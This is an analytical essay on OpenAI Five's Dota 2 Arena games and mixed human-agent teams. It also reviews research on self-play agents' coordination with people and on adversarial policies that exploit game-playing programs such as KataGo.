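The winning teams seem to have been more persistent. GamesBeat reports that teams with at least one victory won 24 per cent of their games. If this is their combined record, they played about 175 games (42 / 0.24), or six to eight per team. Some of the difference is to be expected, since a team that plays more often has more chances to win, and a team that has just won is more likely to continue. Excluding the team with ten wins, the others won 32 of at most 165 games, or roughly a fifth. Most of the winning teams had therefore not found a reliable way to beat the agents.

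Sundstein thought OG would need to play 50 games before it could win reliably. At 45 minutes each, those games would take 37.5 hours, almost half the time the Arena was open. GamesBeat mentions one person who spent nearly 30 hours on the Arena. It was open long enough for dedicated players to find a weakness, but hardly long enough for many teams to master a difficult strategy.

People also had a growing advantage because they could learn from each game and the agents could not. nadipity listed this among the human strengths, along with knowing that they were playing a machine. The ten wins therefore do not show that the team would have beaten an equally skilled opponent that could adapt. But OpenAI had set out to test the agents as they were, and the strategy kept working against those agents.

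## Games on teams that mixed humans and agents

People also played on the same team as the agents, first in a show match at the Finals and then in the Arena's cooperative mode. The Arena hosted almost five times as many cooperative games as competitive ones, but OpenAI published far less about the cooperative games, and most of that describes how they felt to the human players.

### The show match

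After OG's defeat, four Dota 2 commentators played a game in which each team had two humans and three agents. Sheever (Jorien van der Heijden) and Blitz (William Lee) played against Capitalist (Austin Walsh) and ODPixel (Owen Davies). Blitz and Capitalist had played against the agents at the Benchmark eight months earlier.

Blitz's team won narrowly, according to Synced's *Humans Call GG! OpenAI Five Bots Beat Top Pros OG* (2019), which seems to be the only report of the result. *A.I.-Powered Dota 2 Team Beats World Champions, Now Taking On Challengers* (Vazquez, 2019) mentions the match but doesn't name a winner. The line-ups Synced gives for both OG games match those in other reports, so it is probably right about this result too.

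Neither article describes the heroes, lanes, fights or purchases. The agents' habits in other games give only a rough idea of how the work was likely to fall:

- **Lanes.** Because the agents changed lanes so often, a human could have one nearby one minute and be alone the next, with no warning.
- **Fights.** The agents did not save their most powerful abilities as humans do, so they might already have used them by the time a human committed to a fight.
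- **Items.** The humans bought their own, while scripts bought the agents'.
- **Courier.** Synced reports that each team had one courier in the match against OG and that the agents still had little idea how to use it. If the show match had the same rule, the two humans on each team would have noticed this fault in the courier script more than an opponent did.

Synced also criticises the timing of the agents' buybacks against OG. Bad timing would have mattered less to a human teammate, because each hero pays for its own revival.

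Some of the agents' behaviour puzzled the commentators. In *Get destroyed by OpenAI's masterful Dota 2 bots this weekend*, Statt writes that they described it as they played, and he calls it weird and sometimes inexplicable but gives no example.

All six agents in this game used the same policy. Three of them helped Sheever and Blitz, while the other three helped the opposing pair of humans and tried to kill Sheever's and Blitz's heroes. Only the input marking each unit as friend or enemy determined which humans an agent helped.

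Both sides had equally skilled agents, so the winner depended on the four humans, the heroes, the side of the map and chance. A close game would not show that the humans worked well with their agents, because it could also happen if both pairs worked badly with them.

### The cooperative mode

According to The Register, OpenAI initially offered cooperative play only to people who had attended the Finals, whose passes had a registration code on the back. The Arena then opened cooperative play to everyone who registered. Vazquez lists two cooperative options, one for groups of friends and one for a single player. Agents filled the remaining places on the human players' team, and Statt reports that the opponents were five agents.

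The opponents were therefore stronger than in the show match, where each side had two humans. WIN.gg compares the mode to the show match and mentions three agents per team, but a player who joined alone must have had four agents as teammates. None of these reports gives a maximum number of humans, though a mixed team could have had at most four humans.

| Measure | Competitive mode | Cooperative mode |
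|---|---|---|
| Games | 7,257 | 35,472 |
| People who took part | 15,019 | 18,689 |
| Humans on a team | 5 | 1 to 4 |
| Places for humans, over all games | 36,285 | 35,472 to 141,888 |
| Games won by the team with humans | 42 | Not published |
| Games abandoned by humans | 3,140 | Not published |

The cooperative mode drew about 24 per cent more participants than the competitive mode, based on WIN.gg's numbers. The difference in the number of games exaggerates the preference for cooperative play, because a competitive game needed five people who were free at the same time and a cooperative game needed only one. The number of cooperative games used here is the total of 42,729 games in GamesBeat minus the competitive games. The Verge gives "more than 35,000" cooperative games and concludes that people seemed to prefer this mode.

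A rough estimate from total playing time is that cooperative teams averaged two or three humans. People spent about 94,000 hours in the Arena. If games lasted 45 minutes, competitive play accounted for about 27,000 of those hours, leaving 67,000 for cooperative play, or 1.9 hours of human time per game. The estimate would be too high if the total included time spent waiting or choosing heroes, and too low if many games ended early.

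During the Arena, Jonathan Raiman of OpenAI wrote in nadipity's thread that the team would release recordings and that a later post would analyse the results, including those of the cooperative games. But the evaluation against humans in the paper by Berner and colleagues covers only the competitive games. The press reports don't give a cooperative win rate either, and they don't break the games down by the number of humans, their skill or their heroes.

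The lack of results broken down by players' experience with the agents matters especially because, if the convention argument is right, people should improve after a few games with them. OpenAI could have checked this by following each player's results from game to game. It would have had to account for people who quit after a bad start, because their absence would inflate the later results.

The developers' priorities may explain why no analysis followed. When a Reddit user asked whether they would continue to work on cooperation with humans, Przemysław Dębiak said he would love to, but Susan Zhang replied that the Dota team had no immediate plans to.

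### OpenAI's claims about teamwork

In its post on the Finals, OpenAI said the system had developed "a rudimentary ability to be a teammate with humans", although it was trained only to beat other bots. OpenAI called this zero-shot transfer and was very surprised by how well the agents did without the dedicated training it had once thought necessary.

The claim is plausible. Three or four agents with a human teammate could easily have stopped playing sensibly, since they had never been in that situation, and the show match suggests that they did not. But OpenAI also wrote that it had easily turned "a competitive AI into a cooperative one", which overstates the change. The agents had always cooperated with four teammates, and now some of those teammates were human.

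OpenAI added that this ease gave it hope that future AI systems could be very beneficial to people. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told Statt that collaboration was one of the more positive visions of the future. Such collaboration is unusually simple in Dota 2 because the rules give every member of a team the same goal, so an agent never had to find out what its human teammate wanted. In other settings, finding that out is often a large part of helping someone.

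As further evidence, OpenAI reported that its testers felt supported by the agents, learned from them and had fun. In the post, OpenAI does not report how many testers there were, how skilled they were, what it asked them or whether any disliked the experience. It also does not compare these games with ordinary ones, where a beginner with four excellent teammates may feel supported just because those teammates win every fight nearby.

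### The report from 2018

The World Economic Forum said in 2018 that the agents kept cooperating when a human replaced one of them, but it named no source, and later accounts cast doubt on the claim. Statt writes that OpenAI had no idea whether mixing humans and agents would work, and OpenAI's surprise in April 2019 also suggests that it had little earlier evidence.

The accounts can still be reconciled. Someone at OpenAI may have joined the agents for an informal game in 2018 and found that they kept defending lanes and joining fights. That would have been encouraging, but far from proof that the agents could play a good public match with human partners. OpenAI's mention of testers means that people had tried the mode before the post appeared, so Statt's statement probably describes an earlier stage of the project. The 2018 report is therefore best treated as an unconfirmed hint.

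### Signals and plans the agents could not receive

Press coverage of Arena quotes no players from the cooperative mode, though their accounts would be the best evidence of good and bad teamwork. In nadipity's thread, people asked how the agents behaved with human teammates but did not describe their own games.

The agents received no chat messages or map signals, so they would have ignored any plan that a human announced that way. If a human marked Roshan's location on the map to call for a fight, human teammates would see the signal and gather. The agents would respond only once the human's hero started walking, and then only to its position and actions, as they would with a copy of themselves. They might follow if a copy moving that way usually meant an attack on Roshan, but otherwise they might leave the human to fight him alone.

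The humans also had to guess what the agents would do next. Seeing the network's predictions of which towers each agent would attack might have helped. Raiman linked to a video of the first OG game that showed these predictions as lines on the map. With these lines on screen, a human teammate would have had time to join an attack or prepare for one. Reports on the Arena do not mention such a display.

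One user asked whether an agent would act more often with a human teammate, who would make the game less predictable. Zhang answered that the team had not fully researched how the agents behaved in the cooperative mode and hoped the Arena would provide data. The agents made a fixed number of decisions per second, so a human teammate could have changed only which actions they chose.

### Did an agent sacrifice itself for Sheever?

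OpenAI's post also quotes Sheever on her game with the agents. She said her Viper, a hero controlled by an agent, "gave his life for me at some point". As she told it, he tried to help because he was sure she knew what she was doing, but she didn't. She added that human teammates rarely trusted her that way.

She was at least half joking when she attributed the agent's behaviour to trust. To trust a particular teammate, an agent would have to act differently depending on how capable that teammate seemed. OpenAI Five's memory could in principle have tracked this, but its teammates in training had all been equally skilled copies of itself, so it had little reason to learn to tell good players from bad ones. Although its help could look like confidence in Sheever, it probably treated her hero as it would have treated a copy's, and would have helped any other player in the same way.

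The reward for teamwork offers another explanation. With team spirit at its maximum, training could favour losing one hero so that another could escape or win a fight. OpenAI raised team spirit over the course of training, not during each match as The Verge wrote in June 2018. An increase during matches would have made sacrifices more likely late in a game.

The Viper may also have died in a fight that went wrong. Berner and colleagues observed that the final agents were good at judging when a hero with little health should risk an attack. They had learned this beside copies of themselves, which would attack the same target almost at once. If Sheever hesitated or retreated, an attack that would have succeeded beside a copy could have got the Viper killed. Dębiak thought that training against copies had led the agents to underestimate group attacks on humans. Training beside copies may similarly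 have led them to overestimate their chances in fights alongside humans. Sheever's story fits this explanation well, since she says that the Viper relied on her and that she didn't know what she was doing.

Shared reward and a failed fight could both have played a part. An agent that shares its teammates' rewards has more reason to join their fights, including some that it will lose. The three explanations still lead to different expectations:

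| Explanation | If Sheever had played badly until then | If a copy had controlled her hero | Network's predicted reward when the Viper died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in Sheever | The Viper would have been less likely to help | The response would have depended on how well the copy had played | Could have fallen or stayed steady |
| A sacrifice favoured by team reward | It would have helped anyway | It would often have died in the same way | Little change, because the network already expected the loss |
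| A fight that went wrong | It would have helped anyway | It would usually have survived | A sharp fall |

A recording could partly settle the question by showing whether the Viper had a safe way out and whether Sheever's hero survived because the Viper stayed. If both were true, a sacrifice would be more likely. If the two heroes attacked and the Viper died first, the fight probably just went badly.

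The network's predictions would also help. At every step, it estimated how much reward was still to come, and a sudden fall in that estimate when the Viper died would mean that the network had not predicted the death. Berner and colleagues studied the first OG game with a related output, the estimated chance of winning, but they report no such analysis of the show match.

To test for trust, the developers could have given the network two different histories that ended in the same position, one in which Sheever had played well and one in which she had played badly. They could then have compared

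π_θ(help | good history, position) and π_θ(help | bad history, position)

where "help" stands for the actions that brought the Viper into the fight. Equal probabilities would mean that its help did not depend on her record. Constructing the histories would take some care, because a player who has done well usually has more gold and better items, and the agent might respond to those instead.

Testing the effect of shared reward would require more training. The developers could have taken one saved version, trained copies of it with different values of team spirit, and counted how often each copy gave up its own hero to save a teammate. Comparing an early version of OpenAI Five with the final one would not be enough, because the two also differed greatly in skill.

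### Why a win rate would not settle the question

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) says that teams of humans and agents performed well in the Dota games, but that this may have come from the agents' individual ability rather than from coordination with the humans. Even complete results from the cooperative mode might not have been enough to distinguish between these explanations.

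A simplified model shows the difficulty. Suppose a team's strength is the sum of its players' skills plus a number *c* for how well they play together. Let s_H be a human's skill and s_A an agent's. If the logarithm of the odds of winning equals the difference in strength between the teams, a team with *k* humans that faces five agents has a chance *W* of winning, where

ln(W / (1 − W)) = k(s_H − s_A) + (c_mixed − c_agents)

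Suppose teams with one human win 30 per cent of their games, which makes the left side about −0.85. The win rate would be the same whether the human was weaker than an agent by 0.85 but coordinated perfectly, or was as skilled as an agent but lost the team 0.85 through poor coordination. Skill in Dota 2 does not add up this neatly, but a more realistic model would have the same problem.

An average over the whole Arena would be even harder to interpret. If teams with one human won 40 per cent of 25,000 games and teams with four won 5 per cent of another 10,000, the overall rate would be 30 per cent, which describes neither group. In the show match, both teams mixed humans and agents, so mixed teams would win exactly half their games in that format however well they cooperated.

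Two reference points are available. A team of five agents should win about half its games against five copies, and teams of five humans won about 1 per cent of their completed games in the Arena. Most mixed teams would probably fall somewhere in between, simply because they had fewer agents than one team and more than the other. To find out more, OpenAI could have changed who controlled the fifth hero while keeping the other nine players the same:

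- **An earlier version of the agent, about as strong as the human.** If the team did better with this agent than with the human, the difference would suggest a problem with coordination, not skill. The test would be imperfect, because an earlier version might share some of the final agents' habits.
- **Nobody, with the hero left in the base.** If the team did better this way than with the human, the human was doing harm, perhaps by starting fights that the agents joined and lost.

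A comparison with teams of five humans matched for skill would instead show whether people win more often with the agents than with ordinary teammates, if both teams faced the same opponents. The competitive and cooperative modes both used five agents as opponents, but different people chose each mode, and OpenAI did not report how many games were won in the cooperative one.

*Supervised Learning Achieves Human-Level Performance in MOBA Games* (2020) comes closer to measuring what one member adds to a mixed team. The study's program learned from records of human games of Honor of Kings, a team game similar to Dota 2. It played with four highly ranked humans against five humans of the same rank, with different people in different matches. When the program played the hero DiaoChan, its team won 70 per cent of 40 games, and the hero dealt more than 30 per cent of the team's damage to enemy heroes.

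The humans were matched in rank, so an even result is a reasonable baseline. A team with an even chance in each game would win at least 28 of 40 less than 1 per cent of the time, so the program probably helped, though it may just have been a stronger player than the human it replaced. Its share of the damage is less informative, since some heroes deal more damage than others. The paper attributes the program's good cooperation to training on human data, but this test did not include an agent trained by self-play for comparison.

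For the Arena, a similar measure would have to track what the humans contributed. Counting only kills and damage would leave out the work of protecting teammates and placing wards. It would be better to replay saved positions many times, using either the human's recorded actions or an agent's choices for the next few seconds. OpenAI could then compare how the estimated chance of winning changes in each case. Because those estimates come from games between copies of the agent, OpenAI would first have to check them against the results of mixed teams.

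A team can win while its human member feels ignored, so the results of the games don't show how people experienced them. OpenAI could have surveyed a random sample of the 18,689 participants, including those who quit early, and asked whether the agents had come to help, whether their movements made sense and whether the player had changed plans to suit them. It would also have needed to ask the same questions of people who had just played with human teammates of known skill. Without that comparison, favorable answers might reflect only how good the agents were at Dota 2.

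## Controlled experiments on self-play agents with human partners and adversaries

OpenAI never replaced its agents with differently trained ones to see whether the same people did better. Researchers have since made that comparison in smaller games, mostly two-player ones that last a few minutes. Others have trained programs specifically to beat a frozen self-play policy.

### Cooking with a self-play agent

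Six months after the Arena, Carroll, Shah and colleagues published *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. They built a simple version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it in a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns both of them 20 points. The study used five kitchens, some so cramped that the cooks got in each other's way. In one kitchen, neither cook could make and deliver a soup alone.

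Some of the agents learned through self-play, and others trained together in a population. To train agents for human partners, Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen, taught a network to imitate the players, and used that network as the agents' training partner.

The researchers first tested the agents with a second imitation network as a stand-in for a human. Self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves and far worse with the stand-in. Some of this drop was unavoidable because the stand-in was worse at the cooking game. To allow for this, the researchers also trained an agent directly with the stand-in, which showed how much a well-prepared partner could achieve. The self-play agents scored well below that agent.

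Sixty people recruited online then played all five kitchens, and each person played with only one type of agent. The agents trained with the human model scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about as high as the best of the others in the remaining two. Their overall advantage over the self-play agents was statistically significant (p = 0.01) but smaller than in the simulations. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the people learned the self-play agents' habits and adapted to them, which the stand-in could not do.

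In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents failed to use both, and waited beside one while the human filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they acted as if everyone would walk in the same direction, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

The study suggests that OpenAI's mixed teams may have succeeded through the agents' individual skill, but it includes no Dota 2 experiment to test this. It explains why human mistakes matter more in cooperation than in competition. In one invented example, an agent expects 3 points against a perfect opponent and gets 7 when the opponent errs. In another, it expects 8 points with a perfect partner and gets 1 when the partner errs.

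The cooking agents' drop in performance with human partners is a poor guide to how much OpenAI Five would lose in Dota 2. Each cooking agent had trained in a single kitchen, so it could rely on using one pot or moving in one direction, while OpenAI Five had to cope with changing heroes, items and lanes. A Dota 2 map also leaves more room to walk around a teammate. The habit of waiting for a partner to act as expected could still carry over, for example if agents start an attack that only works when a fifth hero joins. A human has much longer to notice such a habit in a 45-minute game, but losing a fight does more harm than delivering a soup late.

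### Other-Play

Hu and colleagues changed the training itself to discourage arbitrary conventions. Their method, Other-Play, uses a game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling it that leave the rules and scores unchanged. In the card game Hanabi, for example, the five card colours are interchangeable. Training works as follows:

1. Before each game, the program randomly shuffles the colour names separately for each player.
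2. Both players use the same policy, but each sees the cards and gives hints under its own colour names. The program translates between them.
3. Training adjusts the policy to raise the team's score, averaged over many such shuffles.

For two players, the method looks for the policy

π* = arg max_π E_φ[J(π¹, φ(π²))]

where J is the team's average score, π¹ and π² are the two players' parts of the policy, and φ is a random relabelling. Ordinary self-play maximises J(π¹, π²), with no relabelling. Suppose a policy uses a red hint to mean "discard your oldest card". A copy always understands this in self-play, but under Other-Play the partner sees another colour four times out of five. The signal usually fails, so training discourages it.

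Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods and paired them with one another. The maximum score in Hanabi is 25.

| Training | Average score with a copy | Average score with separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with an extra task of predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Both additions | 24.06 | 22.07 |

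The scores with copies are almost identical, so they give no warning of how badly some agents do with strangers.

Twenty members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts, each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent from an earlier project. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. Too many mistakes ended 17 of the 20 games early with the self-play agent and nine with the Other-Play agent. Each deck was played with both agents, by different people, and the Other-Play agent scored higher on 15 decks, lower on three and the same on two (p = 0.004). Hu and colleagues call these results preliminary. The two agents came from different training set-ups, so Other-Play may not account for the whole difference.

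The self-play agent averaged 20.99 points with agents that differed from it only in their random starting parameters. Its much lower score with people shows that an agent can cooperate well with separately trained agents and still confuse people.

Other-Play would be hard to apply to Dota 2 because the game has few exact symmetries. The heroes have different abilities, the lanes differ, and the two sides of the map are not equivalent. Shuffling labels would not teach teammates which of them should stun an enemy first. Hanabi also depends on coded hints much more than Dota 2 does, so a mixed Dota 2 team would probably lose less than the Hanabi drop from 24 points to 9 suggests.

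### Training with many different partners

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, returned to the cooking game with a method that needs neither recordings of people nor a list of symmetries. They call it Fictitious Co-Play:

1. Train 32 agents separately through self-play, each from different random parameters, so that they settle on different habits.
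2. Save each agent at the start of training, when it reaches half its final score, and at the end. This gives 96 partners, from helpless to expert.
3. Freeze these partners and train a new agent with them, choosing a partner at random for each game. The partners cannot adapt, so the new agent has to.

The 114 people in their online study each played 20 one-minute games with agents trained in different ways. After every two games, they reported which of the last two partners they preferred. Teams with a Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with self-play agents, agents trained in a joint population, or agents trained with a human model (p < 0.001 in each case). People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agents. The human-model agents again did better than the self-play agents. This confirms the earlier study's main result, this time with different participants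 and newly trained agents.

The mix of skill levels made a large difference. Before the human study, Strouse and colleagues counted deliveries with three kinds of unfamiliar program as partners:

| Training partners | With a human imitation | With other self-play agents | With an untrained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 agents at three stages of training | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| 32 fully trained agents only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
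| 32 fully trained agents with varied network designs | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |

Removing the earlier stages also significantly reduced the number of deliveries with people. Human players often stood still, which expert partners rarely do. One participant wrote that some agents "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way".

This finding is directly relevant to OpenAI Five, which trained against thousands of its own earlier versions but never had them as teammates. OpenAI already had these versions, so it could have used some as teammates without training new ones. OpenAI Five had no experience of compensating for a weak teammate, and Arena was open to beginners. The effect would probably be smaller in Dota 2, though, because a helpless player is only a fifth of the team, while a helpless cook is half of a two-person team.

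Using earlier versions from one training run as partners might not have been enough, because they share much of their history. Strouse and colleagues also consider separate training runs important, and warn that a complex game may need an unrealistically large number of partners. Thirty-two full Dota 2 runs would have been far beyond the means of OpenAI's project, which completed two.

Variety among training partners also helps only if it covers what people want to do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup is quicker to make than tomato soup. All the training partners therefore cook onions, and the resulting agent spoils the soup of a human who prefers tomatoes. Dota 2 teammates all want to win, but they can prefer different ways of doing it. A player who hopes to collect gold for a late fight might be similarly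 frustrated by four agents that attack early.

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested a method that trains partners to use different conventions. In the ring-shaped kitchen, with 25 human users, its agent was the only one to score above the average for an expert human partner, though the statistical evidence was weak (p = 0.045). The study also gives a rare estimate of how well self-play conventions suit people. When the right move depended on the convention, the one found by ordinary self-play worked well about half the time.

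### Varying the game as well as the partner

The 2019 Overcooked study left open whether self-play would do better if one agent had to learn many kitchens, which might require more general habits. This matters for OpenAI Five, whose training varied the game but not the teammates. According to *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a 2025 experiment by Jha and colleagues supports the idea, finding that self-play across many computer-generated kitchens can produce agents that work well with people.

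Zhang and colleagues then trained a new agent with varied partners in varied kitchens. The partners were six self-play agents trained across many kitchens, each saved at an early, middle and late stage. The new agent also had to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on what its partner does.

Seventy-three people recruited online played short games with six types of agent in two kitchens. The new agent scored significantly higher than the other five, and people rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating. It had never trained in either kitchen, while four of the other five had trained separately in each.

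Another of their experiments, which involved no humans, shows that training in varied environments does not always prepare agents for unfamiliar partners. Two agents had to meet at one of two locations to earn a reward, so they had to agree on an essentially arbitrary choice. Agents trained by self-play with many different locations coped with new ones, but did worse with an unfamiliar partner. With both a new partner and new locations, they earned about half as much as agents that had also trained with varied partners.

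Randomizing OpenAI Five's heroes and items may therefore have prevented some narrow habits, such as always expecting a teammate in the same place. It would have helped less with decisions where several choices are equally good and teammates only need to agree. How much this mattered in the Arena depends on how often such decisions arise in Dota 2, which none of the cooking studies measured.

Zhang and colleagues also found that their agent's memory contained information about its partner's skill. They put the agent in the same position with partners at different stages of training. It put an onion in the nearest pot and relied on a well-trained partner to continue, but with a weaker partner it was more likely to finish the nearly complete soup. Agents can therefore learn to judge a teammate's skill when doing so helps them during training.

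Much of this research uses the same cooking game, about which Zhang and colleagues count more than 700 papers. Two of Zhang's coauthors, Liang and Jaques, also worked on the 2025 experiment with Jha, so the two studies are not fully independent. The results with human participants still agree across several research groups, but none come from a team of five or a game where players see only part of the map.

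### Do these results contradict OpenAI's account?

OpenAI reported that OpenAI Five had a basic ability to play with humans, and the cooking studies don't rule that out. Self-play agents in those studies also made soup with people, but less of it than agents trained for unfamiliar partners. OpenAI had no such agents for comparison, so it would not have noticed if OpenAI Five had the same problem.

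The Arena's cooperative mode produced enough games for a controlled experiment. There were more than 35,000, most of them probably much longer than the 2,280 one-minute games that Strouse and colleagues collected. But OpenAI offered only one type of teammate and did not publish the results. Its testers' favourable impressions are not a substitute for measured results. In the 2021 study, people clearly preferred agents trained with a human model to agents trained in a joint population, even though the number of soups they delivered with each did not differ significantly.

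Some of the difference may still be real, because most agents on a mixed team can coordinate with copies of themselves. A team of five has ten pairs of teammates. Six of those pairs are two agents if the team has one human, and three are if it has two. In the cooking game, the only pair is a human and an agent. A Dota 2 team can also win a fight while one member is elsewhere, whereas a cook who blocks a narrow passage stops all the work.

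These differences make a smaller loss in Dota 2 plausible, but they also make any loss harder to see in the results.

OpenAI could have checked for arbitrary conventions without human players. After training Rerun from scratch, it had two strong policies that had been trained separately. It could have formed teams with agents from both and compared them with teams made up of copies of a single policy. If the mixed teams had performed much worse, that would have suggested that each policy had developed its own conventions. No drop in performance would have been encouraging but not conclusive, because the two policies had similar rewards and scripts. The Hanabi agent also shows that success with other programs does not necessarily extend to people.

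### Simulated robots that win by falling over

Experiments with adversaries test whether self-play leaves weaknesses that ordinary opponents miss. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) studied two-player contests between simulated robots, including a penalty shootout, sumo wrestling and a game in which one robot tries to run past another. The robots had learned through self-play against randomly chosen earlier versions of their opponents.

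The researchers froze the policy of one robot, the victim, and used reinforcement learning to train an adversary against it. Freezing the victim's policy made it part of the adversary's environment. The adversary could observe the victim's actions but not its parameters, and was rewarded for winning and penalised for losing or drawing. It trained for 20 million steps, less than 3 per cent of the number the victims had needed.

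In the running game, the adversary won 86 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for the normal opponent. The adversary never stood up, but fell down in positions that made the runner stumble. When the researchers hid the adversary's position from the runner, the runner won 99 per cent of games, whereas hiding a normal opponent's position made the runner lose more often. The adversary was therefore winning by confusing the runner, not by blocking it.

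The attack did not always work. In sumo, where falling means losing, the adversary beat one victim in 88 per cent of games by kneeling in the middle, but it did worse than a normal opponent against two others. Further training protected a victim against the known adversary, but the researchers then found a new adversary that beat the retrained victim.

The study did not include humans, who could hardly have copied the exact positions of a simulated body. Dota 2 gives opponents fewer ways to produce strange observations, because heroes move and act within fixed rules. But OpenAI Five was also a frozen policy trained partly against old versions of itself, so the study gives reason to doubt that playing those versions was enough to remove its weaknesses.

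### Beating KataGo at Go

The robots were not especially skilled, so their weaknesses might have disappeared with better training. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. In Go, two players place stones on a grid to surround territory, and a player captures stones by surrounding them completely. KataGo learned through self-play and is far stronger than any human. It uses a neural network to suggest moves, then searches possible continuations.

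Wang and colleagues trained their adversary against frozen versions of KataGo, moving from early versions to stronger ones as it improved. The adversary learned only from its own moves and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The first adversary got KataGo to end the game too soon, but only when KataGo searched very little. After the researchers blocked that method, a second adversary exploited a more serious weakness by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the entire ring.

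The second adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at a superhuman setting of 4,096 search steps per move. It still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo used ten million steps. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary lost to human amateurs, which shows that it had not become a better Go player than KataGo.

One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games and then used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90 per cent of the time without a computer's help. He even won after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start, normally an overwhelming advantage. Other players later used the attack against several other leading Go programs.

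KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of a game it lost, and often lowered this estimate only one move before losing its ring of stones. OpenAI Five's confident estimates also came from self-play games, so they could have been just as wrong against an opponent with an exploit.

The Go result also weakens the case for relying on public testing. People had used KataGo as an opponent and for analysis since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. Most of those users had no reason to look for them. Players in the Arena did have a reason to look for weaknesses, but they had only four days. A trained adversary also gets far more practice. If it needed 3 per cent of OpenAI Five's 45,000 years of training experience to beat it, it would play for 1,350 years. All the Arena's competitive games, at 45 minutes each,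 would come to about seven months. Humans learn much faster from each game, but they could not search on that scale.

Search made KataGo harder to exploit, but OpenAI Five did not search ahead and so lacked this partial defence. However, a human team would need five people to carry out an exploit in real time, which could make a weakness much harder to use than in a turn-based game like Go. The team that won ten Arena games managed to exploit OpenAI Five, but unlike the Go adversary, it was probably strong in ordinary games too.

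### Defences for Go programs

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. This stopped the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47 per cent of games against a defended version, still using a ring attack.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions and two other defences. A new adversary beat each of them at least some of the time:

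| Defence | Adversary's win rate | KataGo-style search steps per move |
|---|---|---|
| More training on known attack positions, up to May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of training against newly trained adversaries | 42% | 65,536 |
| A different type of neural network, a vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The defences did make attacks harder. Against the program with nine rounds of defence, one adversary trained with little compute won 81 per cent of games at 512 search steps but only 4 per cent at 4,096. A human expert could still carry out several of the new attacks. Most of them used some form of ring, which a beginner can learn to handle after a short explanation.

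Since changing the network did not remove the weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it, though they say deep learning in general could be responsible instead. In self-play, an opponent with the same strength and style may never lead a program to explore such positions. They suggest training with more varied opponents, or letting a program update itself while someone is trying to exploit it, but did not test either idea.

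This means that training OpenAI Five on games by the ten-win team would probably have stopped that team's exact approach, but it might not have stopped a slightly different version of split-pushing. To find out, OpenAI would have needed to train new opponents against the repaired agents, which would have taken much more compute than in Go.

### Exploitability tests from 2025 and 2026

In more recent experiments, exploitability varied between games. *GARIP* (2026) froze policies at different points in training and measured how often a newly trained opponent beat them. With ordinary self-play, the opponent's win rate fell from 52 to 28 per cent in Animal Shogi, a small relative of chess, as training continued. It fell only from 97 to 93 per cent in Othello and stayed at 93 per cent in Hex. These policies had far less training than OpenAI Five, so the numbers do not apply to it, but they show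 that more self-play does not reliably remove weaknesses.

*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) studied programs that play a digital card game. Some programs were closely matched against each other, but their results differed by 28 percentage points when each faced an opponent trained specifically to beat it. The exact gap is uncertain because the experiment trained only one such opponent per program. The Arena's overall win rate could similarly have hidden a weakness.

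Neither experiment involved human players, so the Go studies are better evidence that people can use what a trained adversary discovers. Training a five-player adversary for Dota 2 would also take a lot of compute. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that needs less compute because it searches for situations where a policy plays badly without training an opponent. A similar search on OpenAI Five could have started games with the ancient exposed and the agents on the other side of the map, then checked whether they went back to defend it.
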